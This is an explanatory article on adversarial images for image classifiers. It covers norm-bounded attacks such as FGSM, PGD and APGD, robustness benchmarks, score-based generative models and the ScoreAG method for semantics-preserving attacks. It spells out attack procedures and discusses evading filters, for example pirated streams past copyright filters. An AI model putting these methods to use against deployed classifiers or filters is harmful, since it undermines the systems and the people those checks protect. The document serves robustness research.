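# Semantics-preserving adversarial images made with score-based models

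## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and score-based models

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong although its true class is clear to people. Researchers have studied such inputs in image networks since 2013. Most of them let the attacker make only a very small change to an existing picture, measured with a mathematical norm. A different approach drops that limit and uses a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures, to make images that people still recognize as the right class but the classifier labels wrongly. Such images are semantics-preserving because their true class stays the same however much the pixels change. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues,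 2023) introduces a method of this kind called ScoreAG.

### What a classifier computes

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A 32×32 image therefore has 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 (off) to 1 (full brightness). The classifier turns this list into one raw output, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

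Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the answer is bad. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. It is close to zero when p(y) is close to 1 and grows without limit as p(y) approaches 0. The gradient of the loss describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and training repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the pixels, with the parameters held fixed. It then shows which way to change each pixel value to make the classifier's answer worse. Most attacks depend on this second gradient, which ordinary training doesn't use.

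Four collections of labelled photographs recur in this field.

| Dataset | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 100 | 1% |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 12,288 | 200 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | varies; 256×256 in the ScoreAG experiments | 196,608 at 256×256 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

CIFAR-10 has broad classes such as horse, ship and truck. ImageNet's are much finer, and it has separate classes for several species of shark.

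### Adversarial examples and threat models

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r such that the classifier gives x + r the wrong label and every pixel value of x + r still lies between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's loss on the wrong label. The resulting pictures looked the same as the originals. This surprised people, because it was natural to assume that a classifier which gets a photograph right will also get very similar images right. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different images.

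To compare attacks, researchers state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. A white-box attacker has the classifier's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the classifier and observe its outputs or attack a substitute network and hope that the resulting images also fool the original classifier. A norm-bounded attack must keep the change to the image below a fixed size, usually written ε, in a chosen norm. The images within this limit form a "norm ball" around the original.

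### Three ways to measure a change

Carlini and Wagner describe three commonly used norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many others changed.

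Two edits to a 32×32 colour picture show how the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms differ. Turning one black pixel white gives an ℓ0 change of 1, an ℓ∞ change of 1 (the maximum possible) and an ℓ2 change of √3, about 1.73. Shifting every number in the picture by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, gives an ℓ0 change of 1,024 (every pixel) and an ℓ∞ change of only 0.031. The ℓ2 change is 1.74, so the ℓ2 norm is almost the same for a faint change everywhere as for a single glaring dot.

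The customary limits are small. The norm-bounded attacks that Kollovieh and colleagues compare use an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets and 2.5 for TinyImageNet. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, lets each pixel value change by slightly more than 2/255. The dispute over norm limits starts from a point Carlini and Wagner had already conceded, that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

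### Following the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image matter. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If each value is raised by ε where its weight is positive and lowered by ε where its weight is negative, every change increases the sum, and the total shift is ε times n times the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixel values even though ε stays fixed. When ε is 1/255, the shift is about 12 times the average weight size for a CIFAR image and about 770 times for a 256×256 image. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Theorists have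 offered other explanations, and work on the question continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies it for a common type of image network.

From this argument they derived the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which takes one step of size ε on every pixel value, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Taking a single step assumes that the loss rises linearly, which is not true in a deep network.

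Projected gradient descent, PGD, replaces the one large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. The loop has two moves:

1. Take a small step along the gradient (for ℓ∞, along its sign) so that the loss goes up.
2. If the image has left the norm ball, project it back to the nearest point inside.

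For ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. For ℓ2, if the change is longer than ε, the attacker scales it down to length ε. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The loop often starts from a random point in the ball, and careful testers run it several times from different starting points.

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack, making a classifier seem more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically and leaves the user to set only the number of iterations. APGD starts with a step of 2ε and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves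 the step and resumes from the best image it has found.

The targeted variant, APGDT, runs the same procedure towards nine chosen wrong classes, one after another, which covers all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10. It also uses a different loss. When a classifier puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that computer arithmetic may round it to zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow, even though an adversarial example may lie close by. Croce and Hein's loss instead divides the difference between the logits of the correct class and the target class by a measure of the spread among the largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so inflating a classifier's confidence in this way can't make it appear more robust.

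### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack, and the measured value depends on both the classifier and the attack. Because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for that threat model.

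Adversarial training is the best-known way to raise it: train the classifier on attacked images so that it resists similar attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems,

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, δ for the change to the image and S for the set of permitted changes. The inner problem is the attack, and in practice PGD approximates it. The outer problem is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns. The cost is considerable, since every training step now contains a whole attack. The formula also makes plain what a perfect solution would guarantee, namely resistance to every change in S. About changes outside S it guarantees nothing.

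### How a score-based model makes an image

Every possible 32×32 colour picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of these points look like television static, and photographs occupy thin regions among them. A probability density p(x) over this space would be high at likely pictures and almost zero elsewhere, but nobody can compute it for images, because making its values add up to 1 requires dividing by a total over the entire space. The score is the gradient of the log-density, ∇ₓ log p(x), which points towards more probable pictures. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score can be used without computing this total, which is a constant and so vanishes when one takes the gradient.

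For clean photographs the score may still be undefined, precisely because the regions are so thin. The remedy is noise, which smears the density over the whole space. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, described the gradual addition of noise with a single forward equation:

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

The time t runs from 0, a clean image, to T, when only noise remains. ScoreAG sets T to 1. The term f(x, t) dt is a deterministic drift, dw is a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise, and g(t) sets the strength of that noise. In a common version, the drift shrinks the image slightly as noise is added, which keeps the overall variance level. The forward equation has no learned parameters. With a drift of this simple form, the noisy image at time t can be computed without the intermediate steps, as a weighted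 sum of the clean image and one draw of noise.

A network can learn the score by learning to remove noise from images. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to a training photograph x gives a noisy image x̃. The network receives x̃ and σ, and is trained with a squared-error loss to output (x − x̃)/σ², the vector from the noisy image to the clean one divided by the variance. Many photographs could have produced the same noisy image, so the best the network can do is output the average of these vectors. Pascal Vincent proved in 2011 that this average is exactly the score of the noisy images.

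Conversely, adding σ² times the score to x̃ gives the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability given x̃. If the noising also shrank the image, the result must be rescaled. This average is the one-step prediction, an estimate of the finished image from a noisy intermediate one. It is a blur of many candidates when the noise is high and gets close to a particular image as the noise falls.

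To generate an image, one runs the process backwards. The reverse equation, which rests on a 1982 theorem by Brian Anderson, is

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇ₓ log pₜ(x)] dt + g(t) dw̄

where pₜ is the density of noisy images at time t and dw̄ is again fresh noise. Everything in it is known in advance except the score, and there the trained network steps in. The signs are easy to confuse, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. Time runs from T down to 0, so dt is negative, and the minus sign in front of the score becomes a push towards more probable images. A sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps, often dozens and sometimes a thousand, each with at least one pass through the network.

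The reverse equation adds fresh noise because the score alone would pull every sample towards the nearest peak of the density, and the noise keeps the samples spread out as real images are. The equation reverses the whole distribution rather than each image's path, so noising a photograph completely and then running the reverse equation gives a new plausible picture, not the original. Song and colleagues also gave a deterministic version, which halves the score term and drops the noise. It runs in both directions, so it can convert a photograph into the noise that regenerates it, up to numerical error.

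The terms "diffusion model" and "score-based model" overlap. They come from separate lines of work, but Song and colleagues showed that the main methods of both are step-by-step approximations of forward equations of the same form.

### Choosing the class, and working in a compressed space

A class-conditional model receives a label as an extra input during training, so the network learns a separate score for each class, such as horses or trucks. Given noise and the label "horse", it generates a picture of a horse. Song and colleagues described another method, which uses a generative model without labels and adds the gradient of a separate classifier at every step of the reverse process. ScoreAG combines a class-conditional model with an added gradient like the one in Song and colleagues' method.

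Training and running these models on large images takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that training the strongest pixel-based models of the time would take 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor, and generating 50,000 samples about five days. Much of that computation goes into detail that people hardly notice. To reduce it, they introduced latent diffusion, which first trains an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. The noising and denoising take place on the small grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. With a reduction factor of 8, a 256×256 image becomes a 32×32 grid. They also added a mechanism that lets a text prompt steer the denoising in place of a class label.

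Kollovieh and colleagues used a latent model for ImageNet. Its encoder compresses an image by discarding fine detail, which the decoder then has to rebuild. A photograph that goes through both can therefore come back with small differences all over it, even without any adversarial change.

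## What small-norm limits capture and what they miss

Researchers use norm limits mostly because they make claims of robustness testable, though they generally know that a norm is a poor model of human vision. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, such a claim is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an unrestricted attacker could replace the image with one of something else. With a limit, the exact claim is that, for a given share of test images, no change of size ε or less alters the label. One counterexample refutes the claim for an image, and anyone can check that the change is within the limit by subtracting one image from the other.

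The rule also needs no human judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a classifier's answer is wrong only relative to what the picture shows, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. Somebody has to decide which changes preserve the true class. The norm limit is a proxy for that decision, based on the assumption that a small enough change can't alter the class, and a computer can apply it millions of times.

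A dispute from late 2024 shows the value of a limit that can be checked by measurement. Jie Zhang and colleagues reported an attack that cut a new defence's robust accuracy to almost nothing. Fort (2025), who had helped create the defence, found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its own limit. Each round kept its change within 8/255 but started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the total grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and one exchange of emails settled whether the disputed images were admissible. How robust the defence is remains in dispute. Fort measured a robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of it. The attackers' paper, *Evaluating the Robustness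 of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), concludes that the defence is weaker than its creators first claimed and that the original tests suffered from gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradients an attack follows without removing the adversarial examples.

A norm limit also makes it possible to prove robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the robust radius of an image as the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. A certificate is a proof that this radius is larger than ε. For a linear classifier, the sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples also gives the most by which an ℓ∞ change of size ε can shrink the correct logit's lead over a rival. If the lead is larger than that for every rival, no attack within the limit can succeed. Deep networks need looser and more laborious bounds, but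 the guarantee has the same form. Nobody knows how to do this calculation when the condition is that the picture must still show a horse.

Finally, a fixed limit lets people compare classifiers. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, including two versions of APGD. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They also started from random noise and followed the gradient, with no norm limit, until a network assigned the image to a chosen class, such as cat, with at least 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, against about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks,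 those that confidently assigned a lower-dimensional set of images to a given class also had higher robust accuracy. This correlation is some evidence that the benchmark also tracks a failure far outside any norm ball, where networks confidently classify noise as objects.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

If a 32×32 colour photograph of a horse has no value above 0.9, adding 0.1 to all 3,072 values brightens it slightly, and a person still sees the same horse. But the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1, or 25.5/255, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, eleven times the usual limit of 0.5.

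Even a small movement can produce a large distance. Suppose the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white. Sliding the boundary over by one pixel changes a column of 32 pixels, which is 96 numbers, from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √96, about 9.8. Distances designed to follow perception give a very different ranking. One example is LPIPS, which is computed from the internal features of a neural network. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that an attack limited to 8/255 moved images by an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, while cropping two pixels and resizing moved them by 0.074.

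The customary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits also each allow images that the other excludes, and nothing about human vision favours either limit. The faint shift of 8/255 in every value is allowed under the ℓ∞ limit, but its ℓ2 distance of 1.74 is three and a half times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 just satisfies the ℓ2 limit but is sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

Robustness in one norm carries over only partly to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench under several norms. Their robustness averaged across these norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than under ℓ∞ alone, and in each model's worst norm it was 23.5 points lower. Classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against attacks measured in the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all pixel values.

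Security depends on which changes a real attacker would make. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the video, add a large border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice but won't mind as long as they can still see the boxing, because they want the stream to get past the filter too. Gilmer and colleagues complained that most papers on defences had adopted the rule that attackers may make only small changes, without naming any attacker who would be bound by it.

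Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, also argue that tests with small pixel changes may overlook realistic variation in ordinary scenes. In their attack, a language model proposes edits to a photograph's background, weather, or materials and colours, and an image generator carries them out. With at most 100 queries per image, the attack fooled every ImageNet classifier they tried, including two with adversarial training, more often than earlier query-based generative attacks did.

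Raising the norm limit doesn't solve the problem, because a larger limit also allows changes to what an image shows. Kollovieh and colleagues show a photograph of a tiger shark from which ScoreAG removed a small fish, after which the classifier labelled the shark a hammerhead. The altered picture is 188/255 from the original in ℓ∞ and 18.47 in ℓ2. Given the same distances, APGD made glaring, unnatural changes or destroyed the picture's content. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19. They also added random noise of the same ℓ2 length to the original, a change nobody would notice. Removing the fish, inserting the pineapple and adding the noise thus give about the same ℓ2 distance, though the comparison between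 the papers is rough because their image sizes may differ.

Defenders of norm limits reply that nobody meant the norm ball to cover every harmless change. Carlini and colleagues concede that a classifier robust inside the ball may still fail against realistic attacks, but they hold that one that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. They reason that a less restricted attacker can still make small changes, so a classifier can't do better against that attacker. Rando and colleagues call the norm-bounded test necessary but not sufficient, and add that after a decade of work nobody can reliably pass it. They see little hope of solving less clearly defined problems if researchers can't solve this one.

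Carlini and colleagues also insist that an attack outside a defence's stated limit doesn't disprove a claim of robustness within that limit. Such an attack may still show that the claim has little practical value, as with an early attack that used a generative adversarial network against certified classifiers.

I think "almost certainly" is about right for an attacker who can edit pixels directly. A pirate pointing a camera at a television can't place a precise pattern of ±8/255 on the image, and Carlini and colleagues list direct pixel access among the field's common, often unstated assumptions. The argument also assumes that every image in the ball still belongs to its original class.

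### Changed classes inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues tested that premise on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust classifiers. An ordinary attack changes the classifier's answer without changing which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for changes within the limit that make people see a different digit but leave the classifier's answer the same. They call the resulting image an invariance-based adversarial example.

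Their program took a test image, such as an 8, and searched slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits for the closest match. For the ℓ0 norm, it then grouped the differing pixels into clusters and changed only some of the clusters, which might turn the 8 into a 3 by erasing a few strokes. For the ℓ∞ norm, it used the full allowance of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. One of the authors also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original.

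| Allowed change | Images that became another digit for people | Ordinary classifier agrees with people | Classifier trained with PGD at ℓ∞ 0.3 agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only the images that people saw as a different digit after the change. On unmodified digits, both classifiers agreed with people 99% of the time. Only the middle row is within the limit that the robust classifier was trained for, and it is based on few images. The hand-made changes were far more effective at the larger limit, where 88% of them changed the digit.

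The 0% is expected if training succeeded, because adversarial training at 0.3 rewards a network for giving the same answer throughout the ball, including the parts where a 3 has become a 5. The same thing happened with a classifier proven to keep the correct test label on at least 87% of MNIST images under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 images the program made at this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, but it agreed with people who looked at the altered images only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, agreement fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the label stays the same, even where the altered image should get a different one.

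A classifier that agreed with people on every MNIST image would fail the norm-bounded test at a limit of 0.4, which undercuts the claim that passing the test is necessary.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the two kinds of error trade off whenever the norm and human judgement disagree. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that puts it in another class in human judgement. Some larger changes, such as brightening, leave the class the same. A classifier trained for robustness only up to a limit below ε* may still fail on those harmless changes. If the limit is above ε*, it allows a change that produces an image of another class, and a classifier that is perfectly robust within the limit must get that image wrong. No limit avoids both problems. Designing a distance that avoided them would be as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any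 image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

They observed the trade-off by training classifiers at increasing ℓ∞ limits, up to 0.4. The larger the limit, the less the classifier agreed with people on the altered digits. Even classifiers made robust only to changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Robustness hardly extends past the limit used in training, but the insensitivity to changes of class extended further. A classifier trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to class-changing images at 0.3 and above.

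Tramèr and colleagues argue that such a classifier can still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are centred and upright, with few in-between cases, so crude features work. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives large ℓ∞ changes, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the digits during training makes such features less reliable. This brought classifiers closer to human judgement, but those trained at large limits still did worse than an undefended classifier.

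An advocate of norm limits can answer that 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255 and that this only shows the MNIST limits were too generous. For colour photographs, the examples that Tramèr and colleagues collected from other work also exceed the usual limit. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is an ImageNet class, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

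### People and the 8/255 limit

Bartoldson's group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found the problem at 8/255 itself. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set out to learn why CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far from perfect robustness. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated images and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect training images, the main formula reduces to

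L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants they estimated. Making the network and the dataset larger shrinks the first two terms but leaves E untouched. When they converted the loss into accuracy, the prediction levelled off near 90%, however much computation one spends.

To explain the missing 10%, they examined the failures of their best network, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people later labelled the originals as well. The people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If we assume they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on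 the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the level the formula predicted.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the network. One image of a horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

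These numbers are rough, because three colleagues are a small panel and the assumption about the 7,371 images overstates their accuracy. The network's accuracy without any attack was 93.68%, so it must have misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before anyone changed them, and some of those were probably hard for people too. Still, the comparison with the originals makes it difficult to attribute the whole effect to bad photographs.

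Fort saw something similar with a different defence. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images attacked within 8/255 and a short list of possible classes. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, just as the classifier had. This shows that an attack within that limit can change people's answers as well as the classifier's, but two images and a restricted list of answers give little evidence of how often it does.

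Salvatore and colleagues, by contrast, write that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. Both observations can be right, because the effect on people depends on which network is attacked. A faint, meaningless pattern is enough to fool an ordinary network, so an attack needs nothing more. A robust network resists such patterns, so an attack succeeds only by changing features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made against robust networks fooled people more easily. If so, invalid images will make up a larger share of the remaining failures as classifiers improve.

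People can notice a change to an image and still label it correctly. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to say whether photographs of birds had been altered. The participants, who had seen examples of what to look for, almost always missed changes of 1/255 but spotted more than 80% of the images attacked at 8/255. So the usual limit doesn't guarantee invisibility, though visible speckling usually doesn't change which bird the image shows. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness at smaller limits deserves more attention. A smaller limit would also allow fewer changes to the image's true class, but it would exclude even more harmless changes.

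Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the limit and removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This is also the best reply to the second failure, because most of the errors the benchmark counted were real: 1,902 of the network's 2,629 errors were on images that still passed the validity test. However, someone has to inspect the images, and because each attack alters them to suit the classifier it targets, a list of invalid images made for one network may not fit another.

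## Defining an adversarial image by its meaning

Without a norm limit, some other condition has to tie an adversarial image to its true class. Researchers have defined that condition in different ways, and the definition determines which images count as successful attacks.

### Three definitions

Several later papers build on a definition from Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. (Yang Song, the first author, later led the work on the forward and reverse equations of score-based models.) Let f be the classifier and o an oracle, an imaginary labeller who always names the right class. The oracle answers only for images in a set O, which should contain every image that looks realistic to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

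{ x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

This formula doesn't include a source image, a distance or an attacker, so an ordinary test photograph that the classifier gets wrong counts as adversarial. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) calls such photographs natural adversarial samples and gives the example of a network that has learned to use the ocean as a cue for "shark" and so may mislabel a shark lying on sand. Norm-bounded adversarial examples also fit the definition, so "unrestricted" means that an image may, but need not, be far from any original.

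The set O excludes television static, which has no correct class and so can't be misclassified. Researchers disagree about what else to exclude. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, admit any image with a recognisable class, realistic or not, so a crude drawing of a horse would count. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, didn't require realism either, but they were stricter about recognition. They proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that every human judge agreed was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. A defence could abstain, but it would count as broken if it made a single confident mistake on such a picture.

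For ScoreAG, Kollovieh and colleagues start from a clean image x that the classifier gets right. A second image x_adv is adversarial if the classifier gives it a different label while

Ω(x) = Ω(x_adv)

where Ω is a "semantics-describing oracle". They don't specify what Ω returns. If it returns only a class name, the condition is mild, but if it returns a full description of the scene, hardly any visible change is allowed. They infer that the true label stays the same, so Ω must at least determine the class. The formula also needs a clean image for comparison, which exists when ScoreAG transforms a photograph but not when it synthesises a picture from noise. For synthesis, they require that the image belong to a chosen class and that the classifier give it another, which is essentially the 2018 definition.

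Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, replaced the oracle with measurements of what people answer. Their definition begins with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gives, and a changed version x′ whose pixels are under no norm limit. The changed version counts if it meets three conditions:

1. The label people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
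2. The classifier gives x′ a different label.
3. The average human rating of how real x′ looks is within a tolerance Δ of the average for real images from the same source.

The ratings run from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and Fazlija and colleagues set Δ to 0.2. If real photographs average 0.9, the altered ones must average between 0.7 and 1.1.

Without the starting assumptions, an attacker could claim success by leaving an already misclassified photograph unchanged, or by switching the classifier's output from one valid label to another in a picture of two objects. The definition compares altered images with real images from the same source because many ImageNet photographs are old, blurry or oddly lit. An altered image with the same defects should pass, even though it falls short of ideal photorealism.

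The definition requires an original image x, so it excludes images made from scratch, such as those from the 2018 attack and ScoreAG's synthesis. Fazlija and colleagues also compare averages over many images, so a few obvious fakes can pass in a set of good ones. Even so, all six attacks they tested failed the third condition.

### Same class, same content, no visible editing

A claim that an attack "preserves semantics" can mean that the true class stays the same, that the particular objects and scene stay the same, or that nothing looks edited. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues separated these requirements by considering what different attackers need. Under a "content-constrained" rule, an attacker who needs a picture of a cat can use any cat. A "content-preserving" change must keep the particular subject, as when someone tries to get compromising pictures of a victim past an automatic filter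 and the pictures must still clearly show that person. A "non-suspicious" input only has to seem real, such as a television advertisement that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant while the owner is in the room. An "indistinguishable" input meets a stricter requirement, that people can't detect any change from the original.

The following images each meet at least one of the three demands and fail another.

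| Image | Same class | Same content | No visible editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger shark with a small fish seamlessly removed | yes | no | yes |
| Boxing match filmed from a television screen | yes | yes | no |
| Horse photograph seamlessly turned into a dog | no | no | yes |

Keeping the content normally keeps the class as well, but looking unedited guarantees neither.

The 2018 definition sets conditions on the true class and on realism, but none on content. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign made to fool a classifier, which may differ in font and size from the sign it replaces. SCOOTER's definition combines the class with the absence of visible editing, so a photograph of a horse whose rider had been removed would meet it if the edit didn't show. Whether ScoreAG's definition requires the same content depends on what Ω returns. So none of the three definitions clearly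 requires the content to stay the same, although the pirate with the boxing match and the person harassing a victim both need it to.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 contest that scored class and appearance separately. Five people compared each successful attack image with its original. If most of them judged that the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise it earned points in proportion to its visual quality, which five people marked on a five-level scale. The rules allowed large, visible changes, but the winning team looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would work, trying limits from 4/255 to 64/255. Its average quality mark was 2.85 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for the runner-up. The points for quality seem to have led at least this team to favour the small changes that the contest was meant to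 move beyond.

### A generative model in place of the oracle

Nobody has access to o or Ω. People can stand in for them at the end of an experiment, but an attack may try hundreds of candidate images for each success, and people can't supply the gradient that shows how to improve a candidate. Norm-bounded attacks avoid this problem by assuming that the altered image keeps the label of the original photograph, but that assumption doesn't help with an image far from every labelled photograph.

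With a class-conditional generative model, the attacker chooses the class first and then has the model generate an image of it. Song and colleagues write the generator as g(z, y), where y is the class and z is a list of random numbers that determines everything else about the picture. With a perfect generator, going through every z and y would produce every realistic image, each with o(g(z, y)) = y. The attacker would only have to find cases where f(g(z, y)) ≠ y, which a computer can check. ScoreAG also relies on using the chosen class in place of o's output, with a class-conditional score network as the generator.

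A norm can be seen as a simple version of the same idea. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, show that a penalty on squared ℓ2 distance amounts to a Gaussian distribution centred on the original image, which treats images as similar in meaning only if their pixels are close. They replace the Gaussian with a generative model, which can be trained on versions of the image that the researcher considers equivalent, such as scaled or distorted copies. They call this understanding of meaning subjective, and it has to be, because a half turn is harmless for a photograph of a coin but changes a 6 into a 9. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) uses a written instruction instead of a class label or source image, so the attack has to handle the many different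 images that can fit one instruction.

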